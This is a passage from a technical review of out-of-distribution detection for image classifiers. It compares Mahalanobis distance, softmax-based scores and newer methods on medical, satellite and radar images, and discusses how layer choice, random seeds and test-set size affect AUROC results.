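The gains can be very small. Two versions of the same network improved by 0.42 and 0.08 points of AUROC, and the version with worse softmax scores gained more. Shin and Kim explain that the softmax probability already contains much of the useful information in a feature distance, such as how well an image fits its predicted class. Unlike the two filters, which have a broader purpose, their score is meant only to catch wrong labels. It should therefore accept a correctly labeled image that contains a ruler, which the Mahalanobis filter is meant to reject. They didn't test the score on medical images.

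### Choosing the layer with hindsight

In the ruler experiment, Anthony and Kamnitsas measured Mahalanobis distance at an early layer because they already knew that artefacts such as rulers are easiest to detect there. That knowledge helped the score, and a hospital that doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can't choose a layer this way.

The choice of layer affects which anomalies the distance detects well. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) measured the distance after every operation in a network that classifies chest X-rays. They pasted grey squares into some X-rays and white rings into others. The two shapes were easiest to detect at different depths, and a weighting of layers that suited one shape made the other harder to detect.

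They then tested two real shifts. In one, the classifier was trained on X-rays without pacemakers or other devices, and X-rays with pacemakers were OOD. In the other, it was trained only on men's X-rays, and women's were OOD. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Unfamiliar X-rays and network | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | Mahalanobis, sum over all layers | Mahalanobis, best layer in hindsight |
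|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers, ResNet18 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 64.5 | 75.1 |
| Pacemakers, VGG16 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 66.0 | 76.4 |
| Women, ResNet18 | 57.0 | 55.6 | 64.3 | 72.2 |
| Women, VGG16 | 56.6 | 55.2 | 63.0 | 76.3 |

At the last hidden layer, where most studies measure it, Mahalanobis distance is slightly worse than maximum softmax probability every time. At the best layer it beats softmax by 15 to 20 points, but finding that layer requires examples of the unfamiliar X-rays. An equal-weight sum over all layers needs no such examples and beats softmax by 6 to 8 points, which is a fairer estimate of how much distance could help a hospital here.

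Leaving the last hidden layer out of the sum raises the AUROC to between 66.7% and 71.4%. This choice relies less on hindsight, because that layer had already done badly on the grey squares. But it may not help elsewhere, since the 94.81% on EndoSeg18 came from the last hidden layer. In the CT study, González and colleagues got their best result from the middle of the network, with an AUROC of 96% on the other collections, compared with 81% at the first block of layers and 50% at the last.

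The choice of layer may therefore partly explain the mixed results of Mahalanobis distance. It did worse than softmax in one of the chest X-ray tests by Berger and colleagues, and it also does worse on some satellite images.

Running several detectors at once avoids having to choose one. Anthony and Kamnitsas divided ResNet18 into four parts, gave each its own Mahalanobis score and threshold, and flagged an image if any of the four did. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of familiar and unfamiliar images that a detector handles correctly, was 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum of layers. They tuned the four thresholds on the same shifts they tested, pacemakers and women's X-rays, and describe the result as an upper bound. Combining detectors this way also raises the false alarm rate. If each detector wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, and their errors were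 independent, the four together would flag about 19%.

Even within the right layer, the choice of features matters. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, using four networks trained on ImageNet. For each set of unfamiliar photographs, they kept only the directions in feature space that gave Mahalanobis distance its best result. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But in one network, the directions that worked best for one set made textures and wildlife photographs harder to detect.

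Li and colleagues conclude that neither family of scores measures whether an image came from a different distribution. Softmax scores measure uncertainty about which known label applies, and distance scores measure whether the image's features are unusual. They trained one classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance scored 53.7%, because the training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats.

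They also trained a linear classifier on labeled familiar and unfamiliar features, and even this could not fully separate the two. They treat the remaining error as unavoidable for any feature-based method, although a more flexible classifier might reduce it. Their argument shows that neither kind of score is guaranteed to work, but it doesn't rule out good results on particular shifts, such as the pig operations.

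### A ruler may be easier to detect than black ink

A feature-distance score can lose to a softmax-based score even when it uses the best layer. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 methods on skin photographs with ink marks or colour charts, using 25 training runs. The methods were better at detecting artefacts with colours like those of a skin lesion, such as red ink, than artefacts in black, green or purple. The title refers to a similar effect in an experiment where people counting basketball passes between players in white often missed someone in a black gorilla suit.

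When an artefact's colour differed from the lesion's, feature-based methods lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average and confidence-based methods lost 1.5. On ink in those colours, the 17 feature-based methods still averaged less than the 13 confidence-based methods, at 62.5% against 70.6%. On colour charts in colours unlike the lesion's, feature-based methods did better, averaging 80.1% against 60.2%. Anthony and colleagues report each method at its best settings, including the best layer, so a poor choice of settings doesn't explain the feature-based methods' lower average on ink.

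The effect seems to come from what the classifier has learned to look for. In a separate test, Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize an enlarged heart, which appears bright on a chest X-ray, and added small squares to the test images. Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, it detected dark squares better.

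One proposed explanation is that feature-based methods suffer more because colour changes shift the features along directions in which the training images already vary widely, and Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to those directions. In one network, the directions most sensitive to artefact colour tended to have high variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Removing the five most sensitive directions narrowed the gap between colours for several methods, but finding them required images with artefacts of known colour.

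Ink marks that detectors miss can still make a classifier less accurate. Purple ink reduced the skin classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by about 9. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of only 0.39 with how well Mahalanobis distance detected the ink.

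## Do the same patterns appear in satellite images?

Only some of them do. On satellite images, as on medical ones, a detector's success depends heavily on which class is missing from training and which layer supplies the features. Whether the detector flags an image is also an unreliable guide to whether the classifier labels it correctly. But softmax-based scores seem to work better on satellite images than on medical ones, at least when the classifier was trained on satellite images. In the most detailed satellite comparison, Ekim and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance had the lowest AUROC of six methods, whereas in most medical tests it beat maximum softmax probability. Some figures in the satellite comparison contradict each other, so we can't use it to determine which score is better.

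### What changes from one satellite image to the next

Satellite images of the same field can differ greatly over a year as crops ripen, snow covers the soil, and haze or thin cloud changes the colours. Seasons also differ between hemispheres. When Ekim and colleagues collected images of farmland, they counted April as planting season in the northern hemisphere and harvest season in the southern. Fields can look different from region to region even within one season. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RS-OOD* that fields in Iowa and India look different, though both belong to the class "farmland".

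Satellite sensors differ in resolution and in their spectral bands, the ranges of wavelengths they record. The EuroSAT images have pixels 10 m across and come from Sentinel-2, which records 13 bands, some of them infrared. The xBD images, which show places before and after disasters, have pixels less than 0.8 m across and three colour bands. A house of 100 square metres would cover about one pixel in EuroSAT and more than 150 in xBD. Infrared bands can help distinguish kinds of vegetation that look equally green.

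Image files usually record the place, date and satellite, so an operator can often notice a change in any of these without a detector. But the files don't record whether an image contains a land-cover class that the classifier never learned. Such a class may also fill only part of the image. Ji and colleagues give the example of a small oil spill in one corner of a farmland scene, which a detector can miss if it uses a single feature vector for the whole image.

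A change of season or region is a near shift under Ekim and colleagues' definition, but they call it a far shift in their introduction.

They also describe earlier work by Gawlikowski and co-authors, who in 2021 applied a Dirichlet prior network to satellite images. Such a network outputs a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities instead of a single set, which makes it possible to distinguish an image that falls between two known classes from one that fits none. Gawlikowski's team tested it by treating classes, colour channels and environmental features as unfamiliar in turn. Ekim and colleagues object that most detectors for satellite images assume access to the test distribution and often reduce accuracy on familiar images.

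### How TARDIS labels unknown images

Their own method, TARDIS, dates from December 2024, and they revised the paper in April 2025. It leaves the trained network unchanged but needs a batch of unlabeled images from the places where the network will be used. They call these WILD images, and some may be familiar and others not. The method has five steps:

1. Run a sample of training images and the WILD images through the network, and take the features at one chosen layer.
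2. Shrink the features by keeping only the largest value in each feature map.
3. Group all the images with k-means clustering, which assigns each image to the nearest of k cluster centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
4. In each cluster, calculate the share of training images. If it is below a threshold T, label the cluster's WILD images OOD, and otherwise label them ID.
5. Train a logistic regression classifier on these provisional labels. It then gives any new image a probability of being OOD.

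Ekim and colleagues settled on a T of 10% and a number of clusters equal to 30% of the number of training samples, so the clusters are small. A single training image is enough to make the rest of its cluster count as familiar if the cluster has ten images, but not if it has twelve.

When rivers were the unfamiliar class in EuroSAT, clustering alone had an AUROC of 79%, and adding the classifier as the last step raised it to 97%.

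Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS in 17 setups. Ten use EuroSAT with one of its ten classes held out, and another trains on western Europe and tests on eastern Europe. The rest use xBD, where the network outlines buildings. It either trains on one disaster and is tested on another, for example flooding in Nepal and flooding in the American Midwest, or trains on images from before a wildfire in Portugal and is tested on images from after it.

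As a reference, they also trained the detector with true ID and OOD labels, which should give the best result this design can reach. The AUROC of TARDIS was not significantly lower than this reference in 13 of the 17 setups. This result is limited because every WILD image in these setups was OOD, so a rule that labeled all WILD images OOD would have reproduced the true labels exactly. In use, the detector would have to pick out the familiar images in a mixed batch, which is harder.

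### Highways, lakes and the choice of layer

TARDIS's performance depended heavily on which class was held out. Its AUROC was 100% when that class was sea and lake, but only 56%, close to chance, when it was highways. The reference detector, trained with true labels, reached only 63% on highways, so the features it used can have contained little information that distinguishes highways from the nine familiar classes.

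A likely reason is that a highway takes up little of the picture, while a lake usually fills it. Each EuroSAT image covers a square 640 m wide. At this resolution, a road is a line a few pixels across with fields or buildings on both sides, so most of the image shows a familiar class.

But parts of the network still held the information. Ekim and colleagues compared FPR@95 across ten layers, and the next table gives the percentages for four of them.

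| Unfamiliar images | Layer 2 of 217 | Layer 48 | Layer 139 | Layer 211 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 83 | 21 | 8 | 24 |
| Herbaceous vegetation | 29 | 14 | 10 | 28 |
| Permanent crop | 36 | 14 | 13 | 17 |
| Sea and lake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 32 | 9 | 23 | 77 |

An FPR@95 of 8% implies an AUROC of at least 87%, because the threshold puts 95% of one group on one side and about 92% of the other group on the opposite side. The 63% AUROC for highways must therefore come from a different layer or setup. Ekim and colleagues write that they selected the best layer for each experiment, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

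In the table, new classes are also easier to detect than images from a new region at layer 211, the last convolutional layer. FPR@95 there averages 12% over the ten held-out classes but is 77% for eastern Europe. Training on land-cover labels may explain this, since it rewards features that are the same for a forest in France and one in Poland. Similarly, early layers of the medical networks detected a new scanner better than the last layer did.

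Earlier layers worked better for the building network. On xBD, FPR@95 averaged 46% at the first convolutional layer and 81% at the last. Shrinking the features by keeping the largest value worked better than averaging in most of the EuroSAT tests, but for the two floods, averaging gave an FPR@95 of 0% and keeping the largest value gave 95%.

TARDIS is meant to work without labeled OOD images, but choosing a layer by its results requires them. Its best figures therefore benefit from hindsight, as do those of a Mahalanobis score at its best layer.

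### Is Mahalanobis distance really worse here?

Ekim and colleagues compared TARDIS with five other methods. Two of these work on the network's internal activations. ReAct caps unusually high values, and NAP compares the pattern of active units with those seen in training. The table gives averages in percent.

| Method | New class, AUROC | New class, FPR@95 | Covariate shift, AUROC | Covariate shift, FPR@95 |
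|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 85 | 19 | 88 | 22 |
| Energy | 89 | 20 | 91 | 22 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 90 | 23 | 92 | 25 |
| ReAct | 92 | 13 | 94 | 15 |
| NAP | 93 | 21 | 95 | 23 |
| TARDIS | 95 | 16 | 98 | 11 |

Mahalanobis distance has the lowest AUROC under both kinds of shift, four or five points below maximum softmax probability. Its FPR@95 is slightly lower than that of maximum softmax probability in both cases, so an operator who planned to accept 95% of familiar images might still prefer Mahalanobis distance.

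Mahalanobis distance doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so overconfident predictions can't explain its low AUROC. Ekim and colleagues suggest that they may, grouping it with maximum softmax probability and energy as scores that rely on predictions. The choice of layer is a more likely explanation. If they measured the distance at the last hidden layer, as most studies do, a new region would have been hard to detect there with almost any method.

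A more serious problem is that the figures reported for TARDIS itself are inconsistent. In the April 2025 revision, its ten individual results for held-out classes average about 87.5%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, but the comparison table gives 95% ± 2 for what should be the same ten experiments. For covariate shift, the individual results average 94.6%, but the table gives 98%.

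Rounding can't explain this discrepancy. If one of ten results is 56% and their average is 95%, their standard deviation is at least 13 points. The reported "plus or minus 2" is too small even for a standard error, which would be at least 4 points. The reference detector with true labels, which Ekim and colleagues treat as the upper limit for TARDIS, averages only 90.8% on the held-out classes. They may have taken the comparison from runs that used other layers, but that is a guess.

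With an average of 87.5%, TARDIS would drop from first to fifth of the six methods on new classes, ahead of only Mahalanobis distance. That ranking wouldn't be sound either, because the other five averages may also come from different settings. Their standard deviations on new classes are between 1 and 4 points, surprisingly small for classes as different as lakes and highways. The safest reading is that gaps of a few points in this table mean little, including both the lead of TARDIS and the lead of maximum softmax probability over Mahalanobis distance.

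The comparison was uneven in any case, because TARDIS trains on unlabeled images from the same unfamiliar source as the test images, while maximum softmax probability, energy and Mahalanobis distance don't need them.

### Mapping where a field-boundary model is out of its depth

Ekim and colleagues then applied TARDIS to a network that outlines farm fields. The network was trained on Fields of the World, a set of about 70,000 samples from 24 regions on four continents. Each sample pairs a Sentinel-2 image from planting season with one from harvest season. For the WILD images, they drew 1,200 random patches of land from around the world, each with a planting and a harvest image. They had no labels to guide the choice of layer, so they picked one from the middle of the network.

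The flags clustered in deserts, including the Sahara, Patagonia and inner Australia, and in icy places such as Iceland's glaciers. Ekim and colleagues explain that the training images mostly show moderately moist, managed farmland. The flags therefore reflected differences in climate and vegetation. It is unclear whether they also marked the network's mistakes, because nobody had outlined the fields in the random patches. Most of the Sahara has no fields, so a network that labeled a whole patch there as background would be right even if the patch was flagged.

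Regions with labels provide some evidence on accuracy. Ekim and colleagues calculated the skewness of the detector's scores for each country in the dataset. Skewness is high when most scores are bunched at one end with a tail towards the other. In Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam, skewness was low, so the detector was less decisive, and the network also outlined fields poorly. This pattern might help an operator decide where to collect more labels. But skewness can be high either because nearly all the images look familiar or because nearly all look unfamiliar, so the operator would also need to check the scores themselves.

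The detector takes 0.003 seconds to process a patch of 6.55 square kilometres, or less than four hours for mainland Africa. But this timing appears to cover only the logistic regression, which can run only after the network has processed each patch as far as the middle layer.

### OpenEarthSensing: 189 classes and five kinds of image

EuroSAT's ten classes are few for satellite mapping. *OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger benchmark of 157,674 images in 189 classes, from airports to individual kinds of ship. The images fall into five groups: two of ordinary colour satellite images, one of aerial images, one multispectral and one infrared.

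They trained a network on colour satellite images from 94 classes and held out the other 95. Of the held-out classes, 48 are "easy" because they differ clearly from the training classes, and 47 are "hard" because they are closely related to them. The comparison included more than twenty post-hoc methods, such as Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and ViM.

Two of the simplest scores, maximum softmax probability and the largest logit, did well in nearly all the groups. Maximum softmax probability also beat most methods that require extra training. This agrees with the AUROC results of Ekim and colleagues but contrasts with OpenMIBOOD, where the same score was barely better than chance. Xiang and colleagues plot their AUROC values instead of listing them, so the size of any advantage over Mahalanobis distance is hard to judge.

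Xiang and colleagues also tested the trained network on the other groups of images, where both familiar and unfamiliar classes came from a new source. Average performance fell by about 20–30% when the images differed in angle, height, resolution or date, and by about 30–40% when the sensor type changed. They conclude that detectors are highly sensitive to covariate shift and often misclassify familiar classes as new.

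That explanation best fits the tests of angle and resolution, where the familiar classes looked strange but some images of new classes did not, because they still came from the original source. In the sensor tests, all the near-OOD images had changed in the same way as the familiar ones. A detector that reacted only to the sensor would have flagged both groups, so the drop on those images suggests that the network had become worse at telling the classes apart.

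### When the network has not learned the classes

Softmax-based scores can also fail on satellite scenes. Ji and colleagues tested them with RemoteCLIP, a network trained to match satellite and aerial images with captions. They used five collections of scenes and chose 15 familiar classes, including beach, bridge and farmland. They trained their own method on only four labeled images per class.

The average AUROC over the five collections was 51.9% for maximum softmax probability, 52.2% for energy and 44.4% for ODIN. On EuroSAT, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 40.0%, which means it was usually higher for unfamiliar scenes than for familiar ones. Ekim and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 90% for maximum softmax probability over their ten held-out EuroSAT classes.

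Their network trained on the familiar EuroSAT classes with all 13 bands, whereas Ji and colleagues kept RemoteCLIP's weights fixed and gave it only the three colour bands. The result resembles the weak softmax scores that Wisell and Sekeh found with CLIP on colorectal tissue. It suggests that confidence is more useful when the network has learned the classes, though the two EuroSAT tests differ in too many ways to be sure. Ji and colleagues also mention that some categories occur in both the familiar and the unfamiliar collections, which would bring any score's performance closer to chance.

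The RS-OOD method adds three components to RemoteCLIP. The first is a set of learned text prompts, some describing familiar scenes in general and others describing each class. The second compares these prompts with every patch of the image, so an anomaly in a small area can affect the result. A patch is treated as familiar only if it matches both a general prompt and a class prompt. The third is self-training, in which the system labels new images and trains on those it labels with the most confidence.

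With the prompts, the average AUROC rose from 54.5% to 60.2%. The patch comparison, which was meant to catch small anomalies such as the oil spill, added only one point, and self-training added another four, bringing the average to 65.3%. On one collection, NWPU-RESISC45, the AUROC was 65.7%, which means that about a third of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar scenes were ranked in the wrong order, although Ji and colleagues describe the two groups' scores as having virtually no overlap.

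They didn't compare RS-OOD with a feature-distance score, so their results don't show whether distance would have done better with the same network. The results do show that softmax-based scores can be unreliable on satellite scenes.

### Radar images that look unfamiliar and still get the right label

Radar images offer a cleaner test of whether flags predict mistakes. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) used synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from reflected radio waves as the sensor moves. Their images show ten types of ground target instead of land cover. Each real image is paired with a simulated one of the same target from the same viewing angle.

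Trained on simulated images alone, the classifier labeled only 11–26% of real images correctly. Adding heavy random noise during training raised accuracy to 73–92% on the real images used to choose the noise level. The experiment included 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

The detector used nearest-neighbour distance, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of noisy simulated images. Rainey and colleagues picked four of the networks to represent low, middling and high accuracy, and the table gives the range across those four.

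| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, much higher viewing angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The clean simulated images triggered far more flags than the real ones at a similar angle, yet the classifiers labeled the simulated images more accurately. Removing the noise evidently moved the features away from the training data but not towards the wrong class. At the higher angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, but that test had only 114 images of two target types, so its percentages are rough.

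Across all 50 networks, the share of images classified as familiar was only weakly related to accuracy. The strongest correlation, and the only statistically significant one, was 0.36, for real images at a similar angle. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection can't replace measuring accuracy.

In their results, the detector was more useful for single images. Among the real images at a similar angle, the four networks labeled 76–92% of the unflagged images correctly but only 52–78% of the flagged ones, with a gap of 10 to 24 points for each network. A flag on one of those images was therefore a reason to check it, even though the number of flags did little to predict which network or set of images would have lower accuracy. On the clean simulated images, three of the networks were almost equally accurate on flagged and unflagged images, and the fourth was more accurate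 on flagged ones.

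## Why do results change so much between runs and datasets?

Besides the choice of score, AUROC depends on the random seed, the training images, the class or site treated as unfamiliar, the detector's layer and settings, and the test images. Changing any of these can move the result by several points, sometimes enough to change which score ranks first, but error bars usually cover variation in only one of them.

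| What changes | What its error bar covers | What the error bar leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Retraining the same network on the same images | Other training sets, other kinds of unfamiliar image |
| Training images | Retraining on other samples of the same size | Much smaller or larger training sets |
| Held-out class or site | Differences among the classes or sites tested | Classes and sites that nobody tested |
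| Layer and tuning | Differences among the settings tried | The benefit of picking a setting after seeing the results |
| Test images | Drawing other test images from the same source | Retraining, a new source of images |

Kahya and colleagues, for example, report an AUROC of 90.20 ± 7.52 for one method on slides of uterine cancer. Readers can't interpret the 7.52 without knowing which of these factors varied.

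### One tumour classifier, three sizes of error

The best-documented example concerns a classifier's accuracy, not OOD detection. For *WILDS*, a collection of ten benchmarks for distribution shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains breast cancer. The Camelyon17 images come from five Dutch hospitals, with ten slides from each. Three hospitals supplied the training patches, and the other two served as new sites. The labels are the same at every hospital, so this is a covariate shift, mainly in staining.

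Across ten random seeds, accuracy averaged 93.2% on other patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the first new hospital and 70.3% at the second. At the second new hospital, the standard deviation across seeds was 6.4 points, so two runs of the same code would typically differ by about seven points.

The second hospital's test set has 85,054 patches. If they were independent, the sampling error of a 70.3% accuracy would be only 0.16 points, a fortieth of the standard deviation between seeds. An error bar based on patches alone would therefore be very narrow, and would leave out both the variation between seeds and the 15-point difference between the two hospitals. The patches also come from only ten slides, so they are not independent, and 0.16 points underestimates even the sampling error.

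The standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten runs gives a standard error of 2.0 points for the average. The standard error is useful for comparing training methods, but a hospital would install one network, and its accuracy could differ from the average by much more than 2.0 points.

Koh and colleagues stopped each run when accuracy at the first new hospital was highest, which favoured that hospital. But this choice doesn't fully explain the difference between hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the same kind of network and selected the final version using only the training hospitals. The network's accuracy was 96.6% on familiar hospitals, 78.7% at the first new one and 67.3% at the second.

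Because of this variability, Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on Camelyon17, compared with three on most of their other datasets. But more runs wouldn't show how the network would perform at a sixth hospital.

### Why can equally accurate networks disagree about unfamiliar images?

Training a network to label its training images correctly leaves its behaviour on other images largely undetermined. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different classifiers that perform about equally well on test images similar to the training images.

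To see how this affects a detector, suppose each image in the earlier two-feature example has another feature, x₃, that equals x₁ in every familiar image. This could happen if every tumour with enlarged nuclei had also lost its glands. If one network computes its logits from x₁ and another from x₃, they give identical probabilities for every familiar image, so no test on familiar images would distinguish them.

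The random seed could determine which network a hospital gets, and the two networks give different results for an unfamiliar image with x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 2. The first network's confidence is 0.69, below the threshold of 0.85, so the detector flags the image. The second network's confidence is 0.9997, so the image passes.

Two networks can give an image different feature-distance scores even when their softmax probabilities are the same. If one network keeps x₂ in its last hidden layer and another discards it, the unfamiliar image at (2, 6) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 36 in the first and 0 in the second.

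D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences in ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their AUROC for the disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera had only 287 test images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, so chance alone would probably add some variation. A test that accounted for the sample sizes gave a p-value of 0.007.

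Calibration measures how well a network's confidence matches its share of correct answers. Two of these networks had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. This difference is more relevant to OOD detection than a difference in accuracy would be, because maximum softmax probability uses the same confidence values.

The evidence on skin photographs is weaker. Ten networks varied in accuracy across skin types, but the variation was greater than chance would easily explain for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03). One such result in four tests could well be luck.

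On Camelyon17, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. These networks differed in design as well as seed, and large differences remained after averaging each design over ten runs, so the seed explains only part of the range. The ten networks in *WILDS* don't isolate the effect of underspecification either, because their accuracy at the training hospitals also varied, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

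*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) kept a Camelyon17 network fixed and retrained only the classifier on top of its features, searching for alternative solutions. The accuracies of these classifiers varied more than those of networks trained in full with different seeds. If the classifiers all use the same features, a Mahalanobis score on those features would be the same for each, while softmax-based scores could change.

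### Do detector scores vary as much as accuracy?

These results are about classifiers, so extending them to detectors is an inference. A network might mislabel a patch from a new hospital but still give it a score that correctly flags it as out-of-distribution. Measuring detector AUROC across seeds would show directly how much it varies, but the clearest such measurements here come from photographs, not medical or satellite images.

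In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained three networks on CIFAR-10 at each of seven training lengths and used pictures of house numbers as OOD images. The AUROC for OOD detection varied much more between runs than classification accuracy did. Accuracy kept improving with longer training, but detection seemed to get worse after 200 passes through the training images.

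*DUO* (2026) is a detector built on a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. Over five seeds, its AUROC averaged 99.96% with a standard deviation of 0.04 points when the familiar images were celebrity faces, and 68.04% with a standard deviation of 1.72 points when they came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Results close to 100% have little room to vary, so a small spread on an easy test is poor evidence that a detector will be stable under near-domain shift.

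Rainey and colleagues found flag rates of 48–92% on clean simulated radar images. These rates also reflect differences between seeds, though the researchers picked the four networks to cover a range of accuracies.

In histology, changing the pretrained starting weights can reverse the ranking of two scores. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024) tested several sets of weights on colorectal tissue. With weights from ImageNet, the classifier was 93.8% accurate, and maximum softmax probability scored 84.7% against 76.5% for Mahalanobis distance. With weights from MoCo v2, a method that learns from unlabeled images, accuracy was 95.2%, and Mahalanobis distance scored higher, at 82.6% against 78.4%. A laboratory would therefore choose a different detector for each classifier, even though their accuracy differs by only 1.4 points.

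Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on ImageNet, using 56 networks of the same design, each trained with a different recipe. The type of OOD image (near, far or artificial) explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The interaction between network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone, so the best detector depended heavily on how the network had been trained.

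The analysis includes only one network per recipe, so it can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the seed. Some of the 21% could be variation that would appear if Krumpl and colleagues trained the same recipe again with a different seed.

Some pathology networks vary much less between runs. *Nanopath* (2026) trained two recipes with three seeds each and found standard deviations of only 0.0023 and 0.0004 in an overall score of about 0.6. That score combines several tasks, none of which is OOD detection, and combining tasks can hide variation within each one. Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

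### Sixteen pairs of datasets and no consistent winner

In their main experiment, Tajwar and colleagues tested whether any score performs best regardless of the dataset. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or images of house numbers, formed 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and averaged results over three runs. Because they used no OOD images for tuning, they had no principled way to set ODIN's pixel perturbation. They set it to zero, which leaves only the temperature scaling.

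They then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training images. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 16, on which the first score did better.

| Comparison | All training images | A tenth of the images |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN over maximum softmax probability | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis distance over maximum softmax probability | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance over ODIN | 12 | 3 |

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop in Mahalanobis distance's performance to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. They found some support for this by testing a score that needs no covariance matrix. It averages the squared distances from an image to 20 training images of each class and keeps the smallest average. This score beat Mahalanobis distance on four pairs when they used all the images, and on ten pairs when they used a tenth of them.

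But the smaller training sets also produced worse networks. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79% to 37%, so the features were probably poorer. Training the network on all the images but estimating the covariance from a tenth of them would isolate the effect of having fewer images for that estimate. OpenMIBOOD's histology classifier was trained on fewer images than any of these networks, yet Mahalanobis distance still did slightly better than ODIN on it, perhaps because the classifier started from pretrained weights.

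Counting wins also treats small and large differences alike. When the training set shrank, the winning score changed from Mahalanobis distance to ODIN for ten dataset pairs. In five of them, all with house numbers as the familiar images, the two scores were never more than 1.1 points apart. The change was much larger with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and scene photographs as the unfamiliar one, where Mahalanobis distance fell from 86.9% to 50.9% and ODIN from 84.7% to 68.4%.

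Two artificial two-dimensional datasets show that the ranking of detection scores can depend on the arrangement of the points alone. In the first, the familiar classes cluster around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the unfamiliar points lie far beyond the second class, around (6.5, 6.5). As in the earlier example of overconfidence, maximum softmax probability fails. Its AUROC is 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%.

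In the second dataset, the unfamiliar points lie around (0, 0), close to the decision boundary. The classifier gives them low confidence, so detection by maximum softmax probability scores 100%. Most familiar points are spread around two rings, but one class also has a few stray members around (−0.8, −0.8), near the unfamiliar points. Many familiar test points are therefore further from their nearest training point than the unfamiliar points are, and detection by nearest-point distance scores 32.5%.

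The second result is specific to nearest-point distance. A distance that averages over each class reaches 100% on the same data, because a few stray points barely affect an average. Tajwar and colleagues built each dataset to make one score fail, so their results show that neither family of scores is always better, but not how often each arrangement occurs in real images.

Tuning also changes the results. ODIN's score rose from 81.2% to 96.2% when Tajwar and colleagues tuned it on OOD images, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one. The best perturbation was ten times larger when they used a tenth of the training images, and a perturbation that worked well with one amount of data did badly with the other. Even after they tuned both methods, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 11 dataset pairs with all the training images but on only six with a tenth of them.

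If every run uses the same settings and the same unfamiliar set, an error bar over seeds doesn't show how much the results depend on those choices. On chest X-rays, the choice of layer changed results by 15 to 20 points, and on EuroSAT, TARDIS ranged from 56% to 100% depending on which class was held out.

### How far can chance move an AUROC?

The test images add uncertainty even when the network and detector stay fixed. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the standard error of an AUROC from its value A, written as a fraction, and the numbers of OOD images, m, and ID images, n:

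SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the probability that two random OOD images both get more suspicious scores than one random ID image. Q₂ approximates the probability that one OOD image gets a more suspicious score than two random ID images.

For an AUROC of 0.90 from 50 OOD and 50 ID images, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The three terms in the brackets are 0.09, 0.401 and 2.089, which add up to 2.580. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.032. The 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96, so a gap of a few hundredths between two scores may be due to chance.

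Each image in this test belongs to 50 of the 2,500 pairs, so one odd image can put many pairs in the wrong order. This makes the standard error larger than the 0.006 it would be if the pairs were independent. With 500 images in each group, the standard error falls to 0.010.

Adding images to only one group reduces the standard error of the AUROC only up to a point. Gutbrod and colleagues use thousands of unfamiliar crops in most of their histology tests but only 251 familiar ones. With 251 familiar crops, the standard error of a 60% AUROC can't fall below about 1.7 percentage points, however many unfamiliar crops they add.

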